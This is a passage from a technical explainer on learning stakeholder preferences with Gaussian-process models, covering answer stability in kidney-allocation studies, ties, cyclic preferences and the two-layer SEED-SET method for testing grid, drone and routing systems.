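| Divisive 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 14.4% |
| Divisive 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 14.5% |

On the divisive comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Depending on the comparison, 15 to 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four gave their usual answer less than 60% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six. Answers varied less in Study One, partly because only one of its three "divisive" comparisons really divided people. On that one, people gave their usual answer 89.7% of the time.

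The reversals don't look like slips. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated comparisons they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because on the divisive comparisons the unusual answers took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average than the usual ones. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because in one of the obvious comparisons the patients differed in all five features and stability was still 99%.

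The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the features to each participant's answers and used it to score both patients. On the divisive comparisons, stability rose with the gap between the two scores (rank correlation 0.54), as Thurstone's formula predicts. This is somewhat circular, because the researchers fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers whose stability they wanted to explain. In a later study, the same group fitted the weights only to the other comparisons and found the same link.

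### What 86% means for the model

If a person gives the same answer 86% of the time, the utility gap between the two options is 1.08 × √2 λ, or about 1.5λ, because the cumulative normal curve in the probit formula reaches 0.86 at 1.08.

This limits how accurate any model can be. Always predicting the person's usual answer is the best possible strategy, and in the long run it is right 86% of the time. If a fitted model reaches 83% on such questions, a better kernel can add only 3 percentage points at most. The limit is lower for someone who predicts from a single earlier answer, because either that answer or the one being predicted may be the unusual one. Two independent answers agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%.

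The 86% is an average over people, but the calculation holds for one person. Suppose half of a panel always give the same answer and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time. The average stability is still 86%, but nobody has a gap of 1.5λ. The gap is too large to measure for the first half and about 0.8λ for the second. The average chance that a person's two answers agree is 80%, rather than the 76% it would be if everyone had a stability of 86%. A single λ for the whole panel would overstate some members' noise and understate others'.

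The measure also overstates the stability of people who have no view. Someone who answers the same question twenty times by tossing a coin will usually give one answer more than ten times, so their measured stability averages 59%. With six repeats, it would average 66%.

The ceiling also depends on the mix of questions. Average stability was 93% over all six comparisons in Study Two, which included both obvious and divisive ones. A random selection of grid plans would include many easy pairs, so a model could score well on it and still predict the close ones poorly. Boerstler and colleagues note that their participants had no stake in the outcome and that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. Rural residents might too, and nobody has a stability figure for them.

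Evaluators can get their own figure by repeating a few questions. If the prior variance is 1 and they pick pairs of unrelated outcomes at random, the model implies that

chance of the same answer twice = ½ + arcsin( 1 / (1 + λ²) ) / π

Agreement of 90% then corresponds to λ ≈ 0.23, 80% to λ ≈ 0.49, and 70% to λ ≈ 0.84. The agreement rate is a useful but imprecise check on the evidence formula, which can give too high a noise level. With twenty repeated pairs and 80% agreement, the standard error is nine percentage points, and one standard error either side corresponds to λ from about 0.25 to 0.8.

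### Noise, drift and preferences formed on the spot

The noise term describes variation that is independent on each occasion and equally likely to favour either outcome, so it cannot describe someone whose values change between Monday and Friday. To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients (5,760,000 in Study Two). Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

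Some of this disagreement comes from the fitting, since 60 answers are too few to determine a model. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a participant who applied one strict rule without error. This participant's session models agreed on 88.6% of pairs, nine points more than real participants' models did. The researchers took the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide, but some or all of it could come from noise in people's answers. A person with constant values and noisy answers would also produce session models that agree on fewer than 88.6% of pairs.

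In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate real change from noise, using answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions about two days apart. Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and did so more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. A model of one session's answers agreed less with answers from another session as the interval between them grew. This suggests real change, because noise alone would not make agreement depend on the interval, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

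The researchers then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models.

| Group | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, changing models | 49 | Simplified in the same way, from a more complex start |
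| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Kept weighing many features |
| Unstable answers, changing models | 153 | Kept weighing many features, with changing weights |

The 153 people in the last group are the hardest to model. A neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the 147 people in the first group. When the researchers trained it on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group grew with the number of questions since training, for three of the four training sessions. This is fairly good evidence of drift, because noise lowers accuracy but doesn't make it fall over time. The grouping itself is weaker evidence, because noisy answers also produce changeable models, so some of the 153 may have had constant values but answered inconsistently. Keswani and colleagues also report that this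 group's feature weights shifted increasingly across sessions (correlation 0.74), but their measure is a running total of changes, so it can only rise.

The simplification in the two stable groups has two possible explanations. Participants may have got tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most, in which case evaluators should trust the earlier answers. They may instead have worked out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

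Interviews show that the second explanation is at least possible, because for some participants the questioning helped form the preference it was meant to measure. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another came to treat expected working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

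Some answers may not reflect any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of 0-to-100 ratings that AI developers use. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave identical chatbot exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real view, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

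These percentages don't carry over to stakeholder comparisons, because the 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, the reworded prompts came from only three pairs, and comparing two outcomes is easier than rating one. More important is the conceptual argument by Ghafouri and colleagues that adding noise parameters to the model isn't enough. They argue that a non-attitude contains no information about values, however the modeller treats it, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays fixed. They recommend leaving out or downweighting non-attitudes, and improving the questions that produce constructed preferences.

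PluriHarms also found that the more consistent half of its raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to vary. A person's general leniency would cancel out in a pairwise comparison because it raises both outcomes equally, but it would still affect the answer if evaluators asked whether a plan was acceptable.

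The timing of the disagreements between repeats can help evaluators tell the causes apart:

| Cause | When repeated answers disagree | Effect on a model with one utility and one λ |
|---|---|---|
| Response noise | Equally often within and between sessions | λ absorbs it |
| Drift | More often as the interval grows | The utility is a blend of old and new values |
| Preferences formed during questioning | Early answers differ from later ones, which agree with each other | Early answers distort the utility |
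| Fatigue | Late in a session, with recovery by the next | Late answers count for too much |

This requires repeats both within and between sessions. Study Two and the 2025 study had both, but their stability figures pool the two. Repeats also can't detect a misreading that stays the same each time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, and a resident who always takes "acceptable" to mean "cheap" would be too.

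If the pattern looks like drift, a simple remedy is to make time an input to the utility, by multiplying the kernel by a factor that fades with the interval between answers:

k((y, t), (y′, t′)) = k(y, y′) × exp( −(t − t′)² / 2τ² )

With τ = 14 days, the utility of an outcome today has a correlation of 0.88 with its utility a week ago and 0.14 with its utility four weeks ago, so the model gradually gives old answers less weight. It would do the same if the stakeholder had just grown tired, so evaluators still have to decide whether the latest answers deserve the most weight.

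### Letting people decline to choose

A resident may see no difference between a plan that costs $50 million and one that costs $51 million. If the questionnaire forces a choice, the answer is close to a coin toss, and it takes many such answers to reveal what the resident could have said at once. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a model of this limit of discernibility that the psychologist Luce proposed in 1956. It adds a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference:

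the person prefers y to y′ if h(y) > h(y′) + δ

the person sees no difference if |h(y) − h(y′)| ≤ δ

A preference mainly shows which of two options has the higher utility, while a tie shows that their utilities are close. In the example of Alice's home temperature, Benavoli and Azzimonti asked about the same 19 pairs as before but let her report ties, and she reported two. The model now gave a high probability that she preferred 20°C to 18°C, which it could not determine from 19 forced choices. This single example uses a simulated judge who makes no errors, so it illustrates the benefit of allowing ties but does not measure it.

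Real judges need noise as well as a threshold. If d is the utility gap h(y) − h(y′), adding Thurstone's noise gives

P(y over y′) = Φ( (d − δ) / (√2 λ) )

P(no difference) = Φ( (d + δ) / (√2 λ) ) − Φ( (d − δ) / (√2 λ) )

The person with a gap of 1.5λ picks their usual answer 86% of the time when forced to choose. If they can also report no difference, and δ equals λ, they pick their usual answer 64% of the time, report no difference 32% of the time, and contradict themselves 4% of the time.

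Differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The resident may see no difference between $50 million and $51 million, or between $51 million and $52 million, and still notice the difference between $50 million and $60 million. A tie also doesn't mean that the decision is unimportant. Boerstler and colleagues remark that a decision-maker may be indifferent between two kidney patients, but the choice still matters to the patients.

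People also decline to choose for the opposite reason, when the differences are large but point in different directions. A resident who cares about both fairness and cost may find the rural plan clearly better on one and clearly worse on the other. To represent this, Benavoli and Azzimonti give the person several utilities, and assume that they prefer y only if it is better on all of them. With noise, and with d₁, d₂ and so on for the gaps in each utility, the formulas are

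P(y over y′) = Φ(d₁/σ) × Φ(d₂/σ) × …

P(conflict) = 1 − P(y over y′) − P(y′ over y)

where σ plays the part of √2 λ. If the rural plan is ahead by σ on fairness and behind by σ on cost, each plan wins 13% of the time and the resident reports a conflict 73% of the time. If it is ahead by σ on both, it wins 71% of the time and the chance of a conflict falls to 27%. A single-utility model would treat the first case as a tie, although the resident sees two big differences.

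*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) extends the idea to larger sets. A resident shown five plans keeps every plan they can't rule out and rejects the others, without having to say which plan beats which. The model infers the hidden utilities from these selections, and cross-validation determines how many there are. In simulations, the model was more accurate than an earlier neural-network version, and recording options as incomparable worked better than forcing a choice between them.

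Fitting this model is harder than fitting one with a single utility. Swapping the labels of two hidden utilities leaves the probability of the answers unchanged, so the posterior has several equally high peaks and the Laplace approximation fails. Benavoli and colleagues use a variational approximation instead. The model also doesn't give evaluators a single score per plan, because it leaves the trade-off between fairness and cost undecided when the resident hasn't decided it.

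### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a resident chooses the cheaper plan when two plans differ little in rural service, but the one with better service when the difference is large. Plan A costs $40 million and sends 30% of the new power to rural districts, plan B costs $50 million and sends 40%, and plan C costs $60 million and sends 50%. The resident prefers A to B and B to C because the service gaps are small and the first plan in each pair is cheaper. They prefer C to A because the service gap is large enough to matter. No utility function can represent this cycle, and adding noise to one would only let the model treat the three choices as near-ties.

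*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* replaces the utility with a function of two outcomes, g(y, y′), which measures how strongly the person prefers y to y′. The only requirement is that reversing the question reverses the sign, so g(y, y′) = −g(y′, y), and the chance of choosing y is 1 / (1 + exp(−g(y, y′))). The ordinary model is the special case g(y, y′) = h(y) − h(y′). To allow cycles, the paper uses a kernel on pairs that multiplies where the ordinary preference kernel adds:

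k(y₁, y₃) × k(y₂, y₄) − k(y₁, y₄) × k(y₂, y₃)

for the covariance between g(y₁, y₂) and g(y₃, y₄).

With this extra freedom, each answer gives less information about other pairs. Suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. In the ordinary model, the preference for A over B has a correlation of 0.5 with the preference for A over C, because A's utility enters both. In the cyclic model this correlation is zero, so an answer about A and B doesn't help predict the choice between A and C. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the correlation between the two preferences is 0.5 in the ordinary model and 0.33 in the cyclic model.

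The simulations in the paper reflect this trade-off. They used 30 items and between one and five hidden types of item, with a different utility function for each pair of types. As the number of types rose, the ordinary GP lost accuracy and the cyclic one held fairly steady. With a single type, and therefore no cycles, the ordinary GP did better when comparisons were scarce. The paper then tests both on real data:

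| Data | Items | Comparisons | Accuracy, cyclic GP | Accuracy, ordinary GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 35 | 104 | 78% | 51% |
| Fights between flat lizards | 77 | 100 | 83% | 80% |
| American football, per season | 32 | 213 | 59% | 51% |
| Citations between research papers | 1,025 | 1,000 | 74% | 66% |

The cyclic model did significantly better on every dataset except the flat lizards, although simple logistic regression beat both models on football, with 65%. The paper takes these results as support for the view that such violations are "ubiquitous in real-world preferential data". That goes too far, because none of the four datasets records a person's judgment of value. The chameleon data, for example, record which animal won a fight. The results show that contests and citations don't always follow a single ranking, but they don't measure how often real cycles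 occur in stakeholders' judgments.

A few circular answers don't show that a person's preferences are circular, since noise produces such answers too. A person who is indifferent between three outcomes and answers at random will give a circular set of answers 25% of the time. If the outcomes are 1.5λ apart, the figure is still about 3%. Evaluators who suspect a cycle should therefore repeat all three comparisons several times before they stop using a utility function. The cyclic model also takes a lot of computation to fit, because its matrix has a row for every pair people have compared. For 50 plans, that could mean 1,225 rows instead of 50.

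### Confidence ratings and response times

Evaluators can also get more out of each answer by asking how sure the person is. Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, fit choices and confidence ratings together. They assume that both come from the same hidden utility and give each kind of data its own likelihood. The computer then adjusts an approximate posterior q to maximise

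Σₜ E_q[ log pₜ(dataₜ | h) ] − KL( q(u), p(u) )

The sum runs over the kinds of data, here choices and ratings, and rewards a good fit to each. The last term penalises moving away from the prior, measured at the inducing points u.

The one-comparison example shows why ratings help. After the resident chose the rural plan, the estimated utility gap was 0.65. Suppose the resident also clicks "sure" when their noisy impression of the gap exceeds 1, and "unsure" otherwise. That extra click raises the estimate to 1.13 if the answer is "sure" and lowers it to 0.32 if it is "unsure". Wu and colleagues found that ratings improved the model's fit in two experiments with people, one on the perceived roughness of surfaces and one on preferences between robot gaits.

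Neither task is a moral one. Confidence ratings also bring back a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, because people differ in what they call "sure". A model would need separate thresholds for each person, estimated from that person's few answers. Confident people can also be wrong about themselves, which repeating a question would reveal but a rating would miss.

The same technique could help with the missing zero. In perception experiments, researchers know in advance that people can only guess when a stimulus has no strength, so Wu and colleagues add an artificial measurement that holds the function close to its known value at that point. This sped up learning, although very tight constraints made the model slow to adapt to new answers in early trials. If all stakeholders agreed that a particular grid plan was only just acceptable, evaluators could use such a measurement to fix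 its utility near zero.

Response times are another source of information, and they need no extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model a person accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a rate v equal to the utility difference, and they choose when the total reaches a boundary. If the boundaries lie at +a and −a and the noise has unit variance, then

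P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with λ = 1/(2a). With a = 1, a near-tie takes 1.0 time units on average, a choice that goes the same way 88% of the time takes 0.76, and one that goes the same way 98% of the time takes 0.48. A quick answer therefore suggests a large gap, but it may also suggest carelessness, because a tired person who lowers the boundary a becomes faster and noisier. Keswani and colleagues found that people with unstable answers and changing models responded faster than those with unstable answers and stable models, which would fit carelessness.

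The model accounts for the slow reversals in the kidney study only indirectly. In the model's simplest form, a person's usual and unusual answers to the same question take equally long. But people who find a comparison close are slower and less stable, so unusual answers pooled across many people come disproportionately from the slow ones. This link was weak in Study Two, where the correlation across individuals between average response time and stability on the divisive comparisons was −0.16. Response times also include reading and interruptions, which for a grid plan with four metrics could easily take longer than deciding.

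## Joining learned preferences to measured outcomes

The preference models described so far take a scenario's outcomes as input, but evaluators don't have those until they run the scenario. To decide which of a million grid plans to test, they need to predict how a resident would judge a plan that nobody has simulated. SEED-SET does this with two Gaussian processes in series. The first, g, predicts the metrics y from the scenario x. The second, h, predicts the utility from the metrics, so the predicted utility of an untried plan is h(g(x)).

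### How the two layers work

The model g is an ordinary regression on the simulator's numerical output, and h uses the probit model of Chu and Ghahramani to learn from the stakeholder's choices. On the grid, Parashar and colleagues begin with ten randomly chosen comparisons. At each later step, the procedure proposes two scenarios, simulates both and shows the two sets of metrics to the evaluator, which in their experiments is a language model standing in for a stakeholder. After the evaluator chooses, the procedure refits both GPs. Because h learns from the simulator's metrics rather than g's predictions, errors in g don't distort what h learns about the stakeholder.

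There are two reasons to be unsure about an untried plan, and the two-layer model keeps them apart:

variance of the utility = average over y of (variance of h at y) + variance over y of (mean of h at y)

The variance in a plan's predicted utility has two parts, the first from doubt about the stakeholder and the second from doubt about the system. Suppose a resident's utility rises linearly with rural service, and the comparisons so far put the slope at 1.0 ± 0.3 for every ten percentage points. The first GP predicts that an untried plan would send 50% ± 8% of the new power to rural districts. The cheap plan, already simulated, sends 30%. The expected gap in utility is 2.0, and its variance is 0.42 + 0.64 = 1.06. Asking the resident more questions shrinks the 0.42, and simulating the untried plan removes the 0.64. A single GP from x to utility would give only the total, which doesn't show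 whether to run the simulator or question the resident. SEED-SET's acquisition function, which picks the next scenario, has a separate term for each kind of doubt.

Evaluators also have to average h over all the plausible values of the metrics, because applying h to the best guess can give the wrong answer. Say a resident assigns a utility of 0 to any plan that keeps voltages above the legal limit and −2 to any plan that doesn't. If the predicted voltage is one standard deviation above the limit, the best guess has a utility of 0, but the 16% chance of a violation lowers the expected utility to −0.32. Medical statistics has the same problem when a drug affects several outcomes. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) defines a treatment's effect only after combining a learned preference function with the whole distribution of outcomes.

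The project's explainer, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, describes g as a set of independent GPs, one per metric. Assuming independence is convenient but can misstate the uncertainty about the system. For example, a stakeholder might be willing to give up half a unit of service to save one unit of cost. If the predictions of service and cost each have an error variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the utility has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the true variance is 0.45.

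### Why metrics are easier to learn over than scenarios

Parashar and colleagues compare their model with a single GP that maps the scenario straight to utility. They argue that the single GP fails on the larger grid because its input has 40 dimensions, while the input to h has only four. This is right about h, because an answer about one outcome is informative about other outcomes when the input has four dimensions, but hardly at all when it has 40.

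But g has the same 40 inputs as the single GP, so the difficult dimensions remain. The two-layer model has more data for learning them. Each step produces eight measurements, four for each plan, and one answer. After 50 steps, the two-layer model has 400 measurements and 50 answers from the steps alone, while the single GP has only the 50 answers.

Some metrics are also simple functions of the scenario. The cost of a grid plan is close to the sum of the costs of its parts, so g can use a long length scale for it. With a length scale of 2 instead of 0.5, the typical correlation between two plans in 40 dimensions rises from almost zero to 0.43. Four hundred measurements can show that a long length scale fits, but 50 yes-or-no answers probably can't. Utility is rarely such a simple function of x, because it depends on how cost, service and voltage combine.

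Menn and colleagues' local methods, by contrast, keep the single function but don't try to learn it everywhere. *LILO* (2025) is a hybrid in which a language model turns the decision-maker's ordinary-language feedback about outcomes into comparisons, but the GP that learns from them maps x directly to utility. This direct mapping may be sensible for a scenario with three inputs and a dozen outcomes, but it would be a poor choice for the 30-bus grid.

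### Preference exploration

The two-layer design comes from work on optimising slow experiments. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) addresses trials such as online A/B tests, where each design produces several outcomes and takes a long time to evaluate. Decision-makers often can't state their trade-offs as a formula. Mapping every efficient trade-off wastes experiments on designs that nobody wants, and if decision-makers compare designs directly, they have to wait for each experiment to finish before answering the next question.

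Lin and colleagues therefore alternate between two stages. In the experimentation stage, they run a batch of designs and fit a GP to the outcomes. In the preference exploration stage, the decision-maker compares pairs of outcomes in real time, and they fit a second GP to the answers to estimate the utility. These outcomes can be hypothetical ones that the first GP predicts are achievable, so they can ask a question without running a new experiment. In the grid example, a resident could answer thirty questions in one sitting before anyone simulated another plan.

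The researchers tested the method on four main problems with simulated decision-makers who chose the worse option 10% of the time. They repeated each run 30 times, with three rounds of 25 questions per run. The two-layer methods with the best questions found better designs than the single-GP method on all four problems. Two of the problems, a standard benchmark (six inputs, eight outcomes) and the design of a car cab (seven inputs, nine outcomes), have more outcomes than inputs. The advantage on these two can't come from a smaller input space, which supports the view that much of the benefit comes from using the measurements.

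The timing of the questions mattered less for the two-layer methods than for the single GP. When Lin and colleagues asked all 75 questions after the first batch, the best methods did about as well as when they spread them over three rounds, but the single GP did clearly worse. This helps evaluators, because one meeting with residents is easier to arrange than three.

### Other ways to combine the two kinds of data

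In SEED-SET the measurements are inputs to the preference. They can also serve as a rough guess at the preference itself. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, use them this way to tune an automated car to its passenger. The setting x consists of five weights in the car's trajectory planner, which penalise acceleration and jerk. The rough guess r(x) measures how closely the resulting drive resembles the driving of a range of people. Comparisons by the passenger then teach the model a correction δ(x), which has its own GP:

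h(x) = r(x) + δ(x)

The chance of preferring setting a to setting b becomes

P(a over b) = Φ( (m_a + δ_a − m_b − δ_b) / √(2λ² + v) )

where m is the predicted rough score and v is the variance of the predicted difference between the two rough scores.

The model learned the rough score from 100 simulated drives before the passenger answered any questions. A model that used only comparisons needed 10 to 15 of them, or 20 to 30 drives with a passenger on board, to match this starting point. The experiment had five trials and used a simulated passenger based on one real driver. Theiner and colleagues also tried modelling the rough score and the true utility as correlated functions. This version was less consistent, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating the correlation from little data.

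For the grid, r could be the engineer's weighted sum. Suppose it scores the rural plan 1 unit below the cheap one, the correction to this gap has a prior variance of 1, and λ is 0.5. The predicted probability that a resident chooses the rural plan is then 21%. If the resident chooses it, the estimated gap moves from −1 to +0.13, so one contrary answer reverses the engineer's ranking of that pair. For plans unlike any that the resident has judged, the correction stays close to zero, and the ranking still depends on the engineer's weights. This reduces the number of questions needed if the weights are roughly right, but it brings back the assumption that the comparisons were meant to replace.

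Another option is to keep the two layers and replace the second GP. An ordinary GP has no built-in knowledge that more of a good thing is better, and its estimates return to the average far from the data. A plan that is cheaper and serves more rural homes than anything the resident has seen can therefore get a mediocre score. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, rule this out with eight small neural networks whose weights are all positive, so that the utility can't fall when a metric improves. Each network starts from different random values and minimises

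Σ max( 0, 1 − α (h(winner) − h(loser)) )

over the comparisons, where α is a positive scale that the network learns. The penalty is zero once the winner leads by a wide enough margin, and the spread between the eight networks serves as the error bar.

On six test problems, with 20 repetitions each, the ensemble came closer than the GP to the best achievable utility. A plain linear model did slightly better when the true utility was linear. The ensemble still beat the GP after the researchers removed the monotonicity constraint, so that constraint explains only part of its lead. Wang and colleagues found that the GP predicted choices fairly accurately but gave poor probabilities, which they attribute mainly to the missing scale of utilities.

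The constraint does harm if a preference peaks at an intermediate value. Lin and colleagues give the example of a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible. Voltage can likewise be too high or too low. Choosing a different metric often solves the problem. For example, everyone wants voltage to spend a larger share of the time within its limits.

Wang and colleagues also allow only comparisons between outcomes that have already occurred, because they think decision-makers may be disappointed to learn that a plan they liked doesn't exist. This restriction made the GP version of the method worse. Evaluators who want to learn what residents value can reasonably use hypothetical plans, as long as they say so.

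### The test systems

Parashar and colleagues test SEED-SET on two power grids, a firefighting drone and a route planner, all in simulation.

| System | Scenario x | Metrics y | Outcomes the evaluator prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus grid | 10 numbers | Voltage fairness, cost, priority coverage, resilience | High priority coverage, then low cost |
| 30-bus grid | 40 numbers | The same four | The same |
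| Fire-rescue drone | 30 numbers, 9 of them relevant | Chemical damage, fire damage, spread factor | High chemical damage and high spread factor |
| Urban routing | 4 numbers | Exposure cost, route length | High cost and long routes |

A bus is a junction in an electricity network. Both grids are standard benchmark models in power engineering. In the smaller one, a plan has five yes-or-no entries that place the generators and five numbers that limit their reactive power. The software library pandapower calculates the steady state of the network for each plan. Voltage fairness is calculated from the variance of the voltages across buses, and priority coverage is the share of power that reaches rural or poorly served buses. Resilience is the percentage of time that all voltages stay within safe limits during disturbances such as a line failure.

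In the fire task, a drone circles a small district and decides whether to spray each building with fire retardant or keep looking. The scenario sets the density of the trees, the number of food courts, whether there is a petrol station or a museum, and the locations of some buildings. Chemical damage is the total harm from the retardant, and fire damage is the total harm to buildings the drone leaves unsprayed. The spread factor is one divided by the distance between buildings, so crowded districts score higher. The main text lists nine relevant inputs, but the appendix lists thirteen. The task also includes inputs that don't affect the metrics, to make the search harder.

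The routing task varies the start and end of a route across a city. Its cost metric is a sum over the points on the route, with higher weights for points near schools and crowds of pedestrians.

A high utility means a good plan on the grids but a difficult test in the other two tasks, and in the fire task the evaluator is instructed to prefer the scenario with more damage. Those two tasks test the decisions of a drone and a route planner, and the scenario is the environment in which they decide. On the grids, the scenario is itself the decision about where the generators go. Finding excellent plans there shows what is possible on the network, but not which plan an automated planner would have chosen.

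### Results against the baselines

The baselines are random sampling, the single GP and two support vector machines. The GP and the support vector machines come from *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). Each method ran five times from different random starts, and the experimenters used a formula they had written to score the scenarios each method chose.

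On the 5-bus grid, the single GP did better than random sampling and came fairly close to the two-layer model. On the 30-bus grid, it failed to find high-scoring plans, while the two-layer model succeeded. The two-layer model also scored highest on the fire task. In the routing task, which didn't include the support vector machines, the single GP settled on a local optimum and the two-layer model went past it. Each routing scenario has only four inputs, so this is another case where the extra layer seems to help without a large reduction in dimensions.

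Both support vector machines failed on the two grids. One could draw only a straight boundary between preferred and rejected plans, which Parashar and colleagues think was too simple. The other could draw a curved boundary and was also given the scoring formula, with a setting that controlled the balance between learning the boundary and maximising the formula. The paper reports results at a setting of 0.3 and notes that a setting of 0 gave fast and efficient optimisation. At 0, the method would only be maximising the formula used to score it, so that success would not be a fair comparison either. These baselines are designed to predict choices accurately rather than to find extreme scenarios, so their failure is little evidence of how well they model preferences.

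The paper plots the results as curves with a band of one standard deviation. With five runs, the standard error of each mean is a little under half that deviation. The means are precise enough to support the large gap on the 30-bus grid, but the small gap on the 5-bus grid is less certain.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the second layer, because the two-layer model and the single GP choose their scenarios by different rules. Lin and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by giving the single GP a version of their own rule for choosing questions. It did about as well as with its usual rule, and still worse than the two-layer methods. They also used a known utility function both to answer the questions and to grade the results. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) does the same on three simulated design problems. SEED-SET's grades, by contrast, depend on how well the experimenters'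 formula matches the evaluator's choices.

In the abstract, Parashar and colleagues report "up to 2×" as many optimal test candidates as the baselines, and a 1.25× improvement in the coverage of high-dimensional search spaces. According to *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, a candidate is optimal if its score is in the top tenth, and the methods had equal budgets. The 2× figure is the best case, so MIT News's "more than twice as many" is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

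The coverage figure is harder to interpret. On the fire task, the paper measures coverage by the standard deviation of the chosen scenarios, which are inputs (x), whereas the explainer describes it as coverage of the space of outcomes. A larger standard deviation doesn't always mean a more thorough search. Scenarios spread evenly from 0 to 1 give each input a standard deviation of 0.29, while placing half at 0 and half at 1 gives 0.5 but leaves everything in between untested. SEED-SET scored higher than random sampling, which fills the space evenly, so its scenarios are probably closer to the edges. If the measure includes all 30 inputs, most of the spread it records is in inputs that don't affect the fire.

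### What the model assumes

Parashar and colleagues state three assumptions, the first of which is that the system under test and the range of scenarios stay fixed. If the operator updates the drone's software, the old measurements no longer apply, and evaluators have to fit g again. They can keep h, because what residents think of fire damage doesn't depend on the software. With a single GP from scenario to utility, they would have to start from scratch. But h is reliable only for the kinds of outcome that stakeholders have judged, so if the new version causes a new kind of damage, evaluators have to ask stakeholders about it.

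The second assumption is that stakeholders answer truthfully from a fixed utility function. The kidney studies give reasons to doubt that people do this, and in SEED-SET's grid experiments the assumption can fail even if the evaluator follows its instructions perfectly. The evaluator is told to prefer the plan with the higher priority score, unless the scores are within 0.5 of each other, in which case it should prefer the cheaper plan. The resident who chose the cheaper plan unless the gap in rural service was large used the same rule, which can lead to the same circular preferences. No utility function can represent such preferences.

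How often such cycles occur depends on how widely the priority scores vary, and the method can still be useful despite a few of them. In simulations, Keswani and colleagues found that choosing questions adaptively still works if people's answers are not too unstable and the model can approximately represent their preferences.

The third assumption is that evaluators know every relevant metric in advance and can measure it. Measurement can fail even when evaluators have chosen the right metrics. In another case study, of travel between Sydney and Melbourne, the preferred air trips that SEED-SET generated had an average waiting time of 87, compared with 47 in the real data. Parashar and colleagues attribute the difference to their simulator, which produces long waits too often.

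An incomplete list is a more serious problem, because the model gives the same utility to any two scenarios with the same metrics. The fire metrics are totals over all buildings, so a scenario in which a museum burns can get the same utility as one in which several houses burn. The paper acknowledges that a missing metric can make the testing inaccurate.

### A missing metric, worked through

Suppose solar arrays take up farmland and nobody has listed farmland as a metric. Let s be a plan's rural service and f the farmland it uses, both in standard deviations from the average plan. Plans that serve rural districts well tend to use more farmland, so s and f have a correlation of 0.8. A resident's true utility is

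U = s − 1.5f

What the model learns depends on what the resident sees. If the questionnaire shows only the listed metrics, the resident has to assume the plans are otherwise alike, and the model learns a utility of s. If the resident sees a map of each plan, farmland affects the answers, but the model can account for them only through service. At best, it learns the average utility at each level of service, which is (1 − 1.5 × 0.8)s = −0.2s, so the resident appears to slightly dislike rural service.

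| | Arrays on farmland (s = 2, f = 1.6) | Arrays on rooftops (s = 2, f = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Learned from the listed metrics only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Learned from full maps | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Each model gets one plan right and the other badly wrong. The first would recommend a plan that the resident likes less than an average one, and the second would reject the rooftop plan, which the resident would welcome. Asking more questions would shrink the error bars without correcting the values.

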